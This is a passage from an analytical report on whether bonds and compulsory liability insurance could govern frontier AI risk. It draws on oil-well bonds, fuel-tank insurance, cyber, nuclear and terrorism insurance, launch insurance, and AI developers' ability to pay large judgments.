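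GAO reported in January 2024 that the government held about $3.5 billion in supplementary bonds for removing oil platforms and plugging wells in federal waters, work that would cost $40 billion to $70 billion in total. For most of the difference, the government relies on the oil companies' ability to pay. A company that sells an offshore lease remains liable for the equipment that was there when it sold, so the government can bill the seller if the buyer goes bankrupt. When Fieldwood Energy failed in 2020, some of its obligations went back to the larger companies that had once owned its platforms.

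This rule gives sellers a reason to check buyers' finances and demand a separate bond from them, so a private party with money at stake does some of the monitoring. The rule works only where a previous owner was rich.

In April 2024 the Interior Department issued a rule that would have required about $6.9 billion of additional offshore bonds, mainly from smaller companies. It exempted companies with investment-grade credit ratings, so it still relied on an asset test for the firms that looked safest at the time. Producers objected that the cost would drive small operators out of the Gulf, much as they had objected to the $150 million requirement in 1993. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rewrite the rule to lower the cost.

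## What statistical studies of bonds and insurance have measured

The Oil Pollution Act changed several rules at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of its certificates. A few economists have found cases where little except the financial rule changed and similar firms stayed under the old one. In Texas oilfields and at Michigan gas stations, pollution fell after firms had to obtain private cover. Studies of industrial pollution are less encouraging, because companies can move hazardous work into firms with few assets.

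### Texas oil producers

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to post a bond or obtain similar cover for the environmental costs of their wells. Before that, many could leave those costs to the state by going bankrupt. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the law's gradual introduction to measure its effects. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly operating licence. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose a late one. For a year, some firms needed a bond while similar firms did not yet need one.

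Many of the producers were judgment-proof. A fifth of them had annual revenue below about $27,000, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. He estimates that one abandoned well causes roughly $120,000 in damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, but warns that this figure depends on strong assumptions.

The table shows the share of firms already producing before 1997 that left the industry each year. Years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the rule took effect.

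| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate across all firms that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10 per cent. Most of the oil production continued. In the year of the change, 15.6 per cent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms passed to a new operator, compared with 9 per cent in the years on either side. The buyers were mostly larger firms with better environmental records. The lost output came largely from expensive wells, which may have cost society more than they were worth.

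Pollution fell too. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers accounted for the improvement, while large ones showed no meaningful change. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

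The evidence on exits is stronger than the evidence on pollution. When Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such change, as a comparison, the estimated effect on exits hardly moved (7.5 percentage points), but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 per cent. Half the blowout records lack the permit number needed to identify the driller reliably, so he could not check whether the improvement came from the small firms that the rule affected most. He also dates the falls in blowouts and violations from June 2001, nine months before any firm had to comply. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, but something else may also have changed. Boomhower found that the Commission's other new rules from those two years were mostly procedural.

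The rule drove some small firms out during the phase-in year, before the requirement reached them, without making them clean up their wells first. These firms abandoned about nine wells for every 100 leases, much the same as firms that had left earlier. Abandonment fell only among firms that had posted a bond and left later.

The bonds were too small to pay for much. A Texas company that bonds its wells one by one posts $2 per foot of depth, while the Commission put the average cost of plugging at about $16 per foot in 2024, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow*. Mother Jones (2025) reports that the state still has more than 10,000 wells with no responsible owner. The rule probably worked mainly by determining who could stay in business. According to the American Economic Association's summary, insurers set prices by a driller's ability to pay and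 its safety history. Boyd, by contrast, found that sureties care mostly about solvency. Boomhower's results don't show whether solvency or safety history mattered in Texas. The firms with the least money also tended to have the worst records, so a surety that checked only solvency might have driven out many of the same firms.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

A study of underground fuel tanks gives better evidence that insurers can influence safety through the premiums they charge. Since 1988, federal rules have required gas stations and other tank owners to show that they can pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical versions of the tax-financed state funds that Boyd criticised. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, regardless of its age or how often it had leaked. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan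 and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. Their explanation starts with the premiums. One large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of next year, while paying for the new tanks a year early would cost about $2,700. An owner covered by a state fund would face the same $2,700 cost and save nothing on the fee.

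| Leaks per 100 tank sites a year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, because federal technical standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this additional fall amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years. Cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average, so the savings came to about $400 million.

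Comparisons of insured and uninsured firms often fail because careful and careless firms choose different cover. The Michigan case avoids this problem because practically every owner used a subsidised fund while one existed, and every owner had to find something else once Michigan closed its fund.

The main weakness is that only one state changed its system. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for another event that affected only Michigan. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, although its percentage fall was also larger. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and anyone buying a site would normally test the soil. Nine more states later closed their funds, and the researchers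 hoped someone would repeat the study there.

The study compares Michigan, where insurance was priced by risk, with Illinois, where owners had generous cover at a flat price, which is close to the worst case for moral hazard. Michigan's result shows that insurance priced by risk is better than generous cover at a flat price. It does not show that insured owners take more care than uninsured owners who must pay for their own leaks. Trout's question of whether insurance improves on liability alone depends on that second comparison.

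Insurers could also learn most of what they needed from a tank's age, material and construction. They did reward some behaviour, such as hiring particular outside firms for maintenance and leak detection. But the main precaution was a new tank, and Shavell expected insurers to find such devices easier to check than behaviour.

### Closing the worst sites and improving the rest

Requiring cover can reduce harm by driving out dangerous operators or by making the remaining ones more careful. Yin and colleagues could separate the two effects. Private insurance in Michigan changed which sites closed, but not how many. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. While they were open, the Michigan sites that later closed had about 18 leaks per 100 sites a year, compared with 10 in Illinois. This difference in which sites closed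 accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois.

The other half came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate fell from 8.1 to 3.5 per 100 in Michigan, but only from 6.3 to 3.7 in Illinois. The number of tanks more than 20 years old at these sites stayed level in Michigan and rose by nearly a third in Illinois, which is consistent with premiums leading owners to replace old tanks sooner. In the comparison with Indiana, closures account for a larger share of the reduction, about three-quarters, but Indiana's records lack installation dates for 64 per cent of its tanks.

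According to the American Economic Association's summary, violations fell both because drillers improved their practices and because the worst drillers left. Boomhower's figures do not cleanly separate the two effects, but the number of small firms that left suggests that departures mattered a good deal.

Driving out a dangerous operator makes the public safer only if whoever takes over the work is safer. This was usually true in Texas, because larger drillers had better records. If a frontier AI developer closed because it could not get cover, its customers would move to one of a few rivals, and there is no accident record to show whether those rivals are safer. The evidence that surviving firms took more care is therefore more relevant to AI, but the best of it comes from one state, where taking more care meant replacing old tanks.

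### Moving the danger into other companies

Large companies can also respond to liability by handing dangerous work to a company that cannot pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a small company time to dissolve before anyone files a claim. A larger company can therefore protect its assets by separating the hazardous stage of production from the rest of its business. In a later chapter, they link changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries.

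Small firms may enter an industry for many reasons, so a rise in their number is only indirect evidence of evasion. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares American states with different liability rules for toxic waste, reports more mixed results. Strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, but only when the analysis accounted for the possibility that pollution also influences which states adopt strict liability. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number did not necessarily grow.

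A Supreme Court ruling provided a more direct test. Superfund, the federal law on toxic sites, makes polluters pay for the clean-up, but a subsidiary may be insolvent by the time the bill arrives. Some federal appeals courts used to make the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the ability to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents more protection in regions where courts had used the broader rule, but changed little where courts already used a narrow one.

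Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, matching each with plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. These plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, to reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so they were producing about as much with less care.

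The increase was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts, and among plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental debts. It was much smaller than the changes in Texas and Michigan, perhaps because the ruling mattered only if a subsidiary could not pay. The study also measures pounds of waste rather than harm to people. Even so, it is good evidence that companies adjust their precautions to how much of their own money is at stake.

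The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, finding that one more layer of subsidiaries is associated with 39 per cent higher toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier plants may have more reason to add layers.

A law that required financial assurance only from large AI companies would encourage the same response, because a developer could avoid the requirement by putting a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary or leaving it to a contractor. Applying the requirement to whoever trains or releases the model, whatever the company's size, would remove much of the advantage of doing this.

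### Cases where insurers did little

Michigan's insurers covered a risk that was easy to observe, but insurers' record elsewhere is more mixed. Trout cites Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which describes insurers that failed to contain moral hazard, failed to coordinate with one another, or underpriced policies to win business. Some encouraged clients to avoid liability by complying only on paper or hiding information.

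Trout cites Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue for cases in which insurers did improve safety. The cases in both lists were selected, so neither list shows how often insurers succeed. Trout says everyone agrees that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and that the disagreement is over how often and under what conditions. He prefers a single specialised insurer for AI, ideally a mutual. The Michigan study does not test that idea, because tank owners there could choose among several commercial insurers.

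### Few developers and no catastrophe to count

Michigan had about 26,000 tank sites and, even after the reform, roughly 670 leaks a year. With that many leaks, researchers can detect a fall of a fifth quickly. Suppose instead that there were five frontier developers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, or about one catastrophe every 20 years in total. If compulsory insurance cut the risk by a fifth, there would be one about every 25 years. Researchers would need more than 3,000 years of records from before the insurance requirement, and as many from after it, to distinguish the improvement from luck.

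The harm in these studies is also small enough to insure. An average leak cost far less than the required cover, so the insurer stood to pay nearly the whole loss, whereas it would pay only a small share of the losses from an AI catastrophe far above the policy limit.

Researchers could study smaller AI incidents instead, much as Boomhower counted rule violations as well as blowouts. Frequent incidents would give them enough data to compare insured developers with uninsured ones, or one kind of policy with another. But minor AI incidents may have little to do with the worst risks. A developer could stop its models from leaking customers' data without making them any less useful to someone planning an attack. Studies of fuel tanks don't have this problem, because a leak is itself the harm that the tank rules exist to prevent.

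## How well insurers have priced risks with little loss history

An insurer of frontier AI would have to set premiums before the first catastrophe, whereas Michigan's insurers could learn from thousands of fuel leaks. In an appendix to his 2025 article, Trout examines how insurers in a similar position priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that insurers competently price risks they recognise, even when unsure of their size, but fail badly on risks they never considered. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but he did the research before joining and the company did not pay for it.

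Trout's main measure is the loss ratio, which is the claims an insurer pays over a period divided by the premiums it earns. An insurer that earns $100 million and pays $50 million has a loss ratio of 50 per cent, and the other half has to cover its expenses, the cost of its capital and its profit. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. Trout reads a ratio above 90 per cent as a sign of underpricing or more claims than expected, and one below 40 per cent as a sign that the insurer may be charging so much that it will lose clients.

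### Cyberattacks

In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through corporate networks around the world and cost insurers about $3 billion. Another attack that year, WannaCry, cost them $60 million. Yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance in 2017 was only 32.4 per cent, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout infers that insurers had allowed for attacks of this size.

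The figures do not support his claim. American insurers wrote about $1.89 billion of cyber premiums in 2017, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) by the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. A loss ratio of 32.4 per cent means they paid roughly $600 million on all cyber claims that year, a fifth of what NotPetya alone cost insurers worldwide. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* attributes about 85 per cent of NotPetya's insured losses to property policies that were not written with cyberattacks in mind, and more than 80 per cent to two very large claims. When the estimate of insured losses stood at $2.7 billion, the trade publication Artemis reported that only a little over $300 million fell on cyber policies.

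Insurers call such unplanned exposure "silent" cover. NotPetya is therefore good evidence that insurers do badly on risks they have not considered, but weak evidence that they had priced cyber catastrophes well. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND found most insurers' policies silent on AI losses. Many policies may therefore now carry the same kind of exposure to AI.

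A wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, increased losses on the cyber policies themselves. The average loss ratio of the 20 largest American cyber insurers rose from 44.6 per cent in 2019 to 66.9 per cent in 2020, and three of them paid out more than they earned. The broker Aon put the ratio for the whole market at 66 per cent in 2021, according to *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022). The American Academy of Actuaries reports that the ratio averaged between 40 and 50 per cent from 2022 to 2024.

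Trout blames the jump on COVID-19. Hardly anyone had foreseen that staff would suddenly work from home on poorly secured connections, or that criminals would exploit public anxiety. He is probably partly right, but the rise may have started earlier. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projects a final loss ratio of 37 per cent for cyber policies written at Lloyd's of London in 2015 and 129 per cent for those written in 2019. Many of the 2019 policies were still in force when the pandemic began, so the projection doesn't show how much of the rise would have happened without it.

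Loss ratios have since returned to their pre-pandemic levels, but premiums have not, although he says both have. Domestic insurers' cyber premiums rose from $2.25 billion in 2019 to $7.08 billion in 2024, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), while the number of policies grew by only about a third. The average premium per policy rose from about $680 to about $1,620. Some of that increase may reflect larger policies, but insurers also raised deductibles and put lower limits on particular kinds of loss, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024). Insurers recovered from the ransomware losses within about two years by charging more and covering less, but a company that had charged too little to insure a catastrophe might not survive long enough to do the same.

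American cyber insurance rates fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, even though the loss ratio had risen from 48.7 per cent in 2024 to 53 per cent in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). That ratio is still within the normal target, but the final figure could be worse because third-party claims, which take longer to settle, are growing by about 30 per cent (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*). An analyst at the rating agency AM Best, quoted by Reinsurance News, contrasts current pricing with the ransomware surge, when prices rose immediately.

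Normal loss ratios would also be weak evidence that insurers had priced catastrophes correctly. One estimate that Trout lists puts the insured cost of a once-in-250-years cyber disaster in the United States at $30 billion, more than three times the $9.46 billion that American clients paid in cyber premiums in 2025. Spread over 250 years, that cost is $120 million a year, or a little over 1 per cent of those premiums. An insurer that ignored the risk would therefore have almost the same loss ratio in an ordinary year as one that had priced it perfectly.

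### Pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism

Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They had long used historical death rates and epidemiological models to plan for epidemics, and European solvency rules require them to hold capital for a pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did much worse, because they had not expected governments to close whole economies for months. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

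Insurers' record on nuclear power is the most impressive of the four cases. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were charging as if a reactor core would be seriously damaged once every 400 years of operation. The latest government study at the time, published in 1975, had estimated once every 20,000 years. A 1992 retrospective study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the insurers had been much closer to the true rate. The surcharges that American Nuclear Insurers adds for poorly run plants also track the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' safety index, even though that index is normally private. This suggests that the insurers' engineers can tell better plants from worse ones.

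The figure of one in 400 may be too high. The study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, when insurers had just seen a meltdown. A premium also includes a margin for uncertainty and the cost of capital, so it overstates how likely the insurer thinks an accident is. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, while a rate of one in 400 would imply ten or more. Reactors have become much safer, which may explain the difference, but the insurers' estimate was at best right for the reactors of the 1970s. The insurers also had the advantage of a fixed policy limit on their losses.

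Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, in 2001 dollars, out of about $80 billion in total damage. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Large construction projects stalled because banks often require terrorism insurance before they lend (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*).

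He classes the attacks as a risk that insurers had never considered, but earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and one, in 1993, was a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. Insurers knew that terrorists attacked large buildings, including this one, and still charged nothing for the risk. Insurers of lost business income had also considered pandemics, since they believed their policies excluded them. In both cases the insurers knew of the danger but misjudged its scale or the wording of their policies.

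A narrower version of Trout's conclusion fits the cases better. Recognising a risk was not enough, and insurers did well where they had also named it in the policy or the capital rules, charged for it and limited their possible losses. This matters for AI because insurers almost certainly know about the risk of AI catastrophes already, and Trout expects them to respond to a warning mainly by writing new exclusions. By April 2026, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

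### The case against relying on insurers

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the insurance scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers have stayed profitable without making anyone safer. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, reward those measures with lower premiums, and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff find that the market grew but the rest of the plan failed.

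Cyber insurers lacked data from the start. American companies had to disclose thefts of personal information but could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did. Attackers also changed their methods as defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the surge in ransomware surprised insurers so much that they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

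Cyber insurers struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Technical inspections would have been more accurate, but they cost money and annoyed clients, and brokers could take the business to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. This kept them solvent, but clients learned that spending on security would not reduce their premiums.

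Insurers required some security measures but had little evidence about which ones worked best, partly because they also pay for their clients' legal defence. The lawyers they send in after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards failed, because a plaintiff could use the record in court. This saves the insurer money on that claim but leaves it without information that would help it prevent later ones.

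Finally, cyber insurers could not spread the largest risks. Unlike a hurricane, which strikes one region, a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hit clients in every country and industry at once. Many insurers responded by excluding attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and by limiting how much cover they sold. Schwarcz and Wolff expect each of these problems to recur with AI, where a few developers supply models to most other companies and experts disagree even more about which safeguards work. They conclude that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests in advance. Congress did not order wide reporting of cyberattacks until 2022, two decades after California's first law on data breaches.

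Some figures suggest that cyber insurers understand their risks a little better than this account implies. The table shows loss ratios from the NAIC reports for six large American cyber insurers.

| Insurer | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 25% | 11% | 12% |
| Beazley | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| AIG | 101% | 79% | 49% |
| CNA | 106% | 36% | 75% |
| Liberty Mutual | 30% | 74% | 71% |
| Zurich | 40% | 64% | 78% |

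Hartford had the lowest or second-lowest ratio of the six in all three years, which is hard to attribute to luck. But it may sell to safer kinds of business, or charge more, without being able to tell a careful company from a careless one in the same industry. Liberty Mutual and Zurich went from good results to poor ones. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* finds that cyber insurers stay profitable partly by leaving or repricing whole segments that perform badly. That takes skill, but it is the same crude sorting that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

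### What survives of Trout's reply

Trout accepts much of the criticism, including the point about lawyers, but answers that insurers have other ways to influence their clients. They can refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, even if they can't measure how much each safeguard is worth. Cyber insurers now broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for intruders. They have also begun scanning clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack a model.

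Conditions of this kind can raise the minimum standard where a known safeguard exists. It is hard to say how much they have achieved, because attackers may have become more active and there is no comparison group of similar uninsured companies. NAIC reports that companies' security has improved, and the average ransom that Aon's American clients paid fell by 77 per cent in 2024. However, the number of claims rose by almost 40 per cent that year while the number of policies stayed level. In 2025 the number of claims rose by another 20 per cent, more slowly than the number of policies.

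For frontier AI, insurers would first need safeguards that work, and nobody has an equivalent of multi-factor authentication for a model that might help design a pathogen. Schwarcz and Wolff are therefore more persuasive, at least for the largest risks. Trout rightly notes that testers can attack an AI system cheaply and repeatedly, which nobody could do with a working reactor. Such tests should help insurers find common failures, but they are less informative about a failure so rare that no test has produced it.

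His most original reply is that crude premiums can still limit the amount of risky activity. If an insurer charges a developer according to how widely it deploys its models, the developer pays more as it expands, whether or not the insurer can judge its safety work. The firm in the earlier worked example limited its activity when cover was compulsory and its insurer could not observe its precautions.

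This argument holds in theory, but it depends on the premium being large and rising with the dangerous part of the business. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At those rates a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which would hardly slow a company with billions in revenue. Revenue is also a poor proxy for catastrophic risk, because a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before earning anything from it. The computing power used in training would be a better basis for premiums, although it would not reflect how carefully the developer handled the model.

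Trout also objects that regulators would struggle with the same lack of data, since most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that they would. But a regulator can compel every company to report incidents, whereas an insurer that asks too many questions may lose the client. Both sides support reporting rules and think such rules would make insurers more useful.

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they expect AI cover to grow from small beginnings, as cyber cover did. They describe cyber insurance as a $16.6 billion business in the United States, but the NAIC gives that as the worldwide figure for 2023 and puts the American share at $9.84 billion. Growth on either scale shows that insurers will eventually sell policies for a new risk. But cyber insurers kept limits low and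 excluded the worst attacks as the market grew, so its growth is a poor guide to whether anyone will insure an AI catastrophe.

### Sharing terrorism losses with the government

When insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial clients, who may turn it down. In return, the federal government promises to pay part of the losses from a large attack. Congress has extended the programme several times, most recently in 2019, to the end of 2027.

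The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent of the premiums it earned the year before on the kinds of policy the Act covers. The government pays 80 per cent of losses above that. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums that faced $1 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, or $360 million in all. The government would pay the other $640 million. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for any part of total losses above $100 billion in a year.

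Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Except after the largest attacks, the Treasury must recover 140 per cent of what it spent by adding a surcharge to commercial insurance policies across the country. Like the oil-spill tax, the surcharge does not vary with how careful each policyholder is, but insurers bear part of the losses themselves and so have some reason to reward care. A market in terrorism models has developed since 2001, and underwriters tell Trout that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

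The US Treasury has never certified an attack under the federal terrorism insurance programme, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so the programme has never paid a claim. It has kept terrorism cover on sale, but nobody knows how quickly it would pay or whether Congress would change the rules after a disaster. Trout values the programme more for making insurers model specific scenarios, so that they consider attacks they might otherwise overlook. A comparable scheme for AI could do the same. It would also have to define which AI catastrophes could be certified, and investigators may find it harder to show that an AI model caused a disaster than that terrorists did.

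### Calculating the cover for a rocket launch

American space law handles missing loss data by having a regulator calculate how much insurance each launch needs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, estimates the "maximum probable loss" before a rocket flies. This is the largest loss with a probability of at least one in 10 million for harm to the public, or one in 100,000 for damage to government property. The company must buy insurance for that amount or show that it can pay.

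Suppose analysts conclude that a launch has a one in a million chance of doing $50 million of harm to the public, a one in 8 million chance of doing $200 million, and a one in 50 million chance of doing $2 billion. The company would need $200 million of cover, because the $2 billion accident is too unlikely to count. The law also caps the requirement at $500 million for harm to the public and $100 million for government property, or less if insurers do not sell that much at a reasonable price.

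The government promises to pay public claims above the insured amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (roughly $4 billion today), if Congress approves the money. The launch company is responsible for anything beyond that. No licensed launch has caused claims above the insured amount, so this promise, like the one for terrorism, has never cost taxpayers anything.

The method suits rockets because engineers can model how a vehicle might break up, where the debris would land and how many people live there. The result still depends on assumptions that can become outdated. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, the figure it had used since 1988. With AI, the probabilities are in dispute, and nobody can say which losses have a one in 10 million chance of occurring. If a regulator applied that threshold strictly, the calculated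 loss would probably exceed what insurers could cover, and the legal cap would set the requirement instead.

The FAA also does its own review of the risk to the public before it licenses a launch, and it can refuse a license no matter how much insurance the company has bought.

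## What AI developers can pay and what cover they can buy in late 2026

After an accident, a frontier developer can pay victims from its own money, its insurance, or whatever its investors are willing to add. In his December 2025 article, Trout asked which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. He chose that amount because he thinks no company has more insurance than that. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. Part of his answer is out of date because some developers have since become much richer, but the insurance they can buy is still tiny compared with their wealth.

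### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Trout considered Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft safe because each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The start-ups mostly owned things that creditors cannot easily sell, such as algorithms and brands. Much of their value was also in their staff, who could leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

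| Developer | After a $20 billion judgment, 2025 | After a $20 billion judgment, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Solvent | Solvent |
| Anthropic | Probably bankrupt, unless investors helped | Solvent |
| OpenAI | Uncertain | Probably dependent on investors |
| xAI | Safer than the other start-ups | Probably dependent on its owner |
| Mistral, Cohere | Probably bankrupt | Probably bankrupt |

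Anthropic's position has changed the most. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion. By the time it applied to list its shares in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $20 billion judgment would take less than a sixth of the money on hand. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from a rise in its share price, which led it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period.

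Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). Existing shareholders were also selling, and the company receives nothing from their shares (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, Anthropic, 2026). Even if Anthropic had received the full $81 billion, it would have had at most about $212 billion in cash.

OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). At that rate, $20 billion is about six months of losses. Investors have funded such losses because they expect growth. They may be less willing to fund a judgment, which would only pay for past harm, and less willing to provide money at all if growth slows.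 OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to Fortune (2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*), although the company describes itself as "rapidly growing".

Trout thought xAI financially safer than the other start-ups partly because it was backed by Elon Musk, who was then worth about $374 billion. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but victims could not rely on him to do so, because shareholders do not normally owe a company's debts. If xAI owned the chips in its Colossus supercomputer, they were a more reliable asset, worth about $4 billion.

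Smaller developers could not pay anything close to $20 billion. In 2025 Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. A developer that publishes its model's weights, so that anyone can run the model, may earn nothing from the copies other people run, and it cannot withdraw them after an accident. If it is based abroad and owns little in the United States, victims could win in an American court and collect nothing.

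Compulsory insurance would therefore add most to the incentives of small developers, as Trout also concludes. Alphabet and Anthropic already have far more to lose, so a $20 billion policy would add much less to theirs.

### Why market value is not cash for victims

Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent on their first day, which gave the company a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion. That is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The shares belong to investors, and a court cannot order them to hand the shares over to pay the company's debts. If the company fails, investors may lose the full value of their shares, but they owe nothing more to the people it harmed.

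The company could sell new shares to pay a judgment. To raise $100 billion at the first-day price, it would have to increase the number of shares by about 6 per cent. If a catastrophe had cut the price by 90 per cent, the increase would be 57 per cent, and buyers would know their money was going straight to the victims. If the company owed more than its business was worth, nobody would have a reason to buy.

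The share price can also fall without an accident. Anthropic's shares dropped below the offer price within a week of listing, as Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. The fall from the first day's close erased at least $250 billion of market value, more than the company held in cash.

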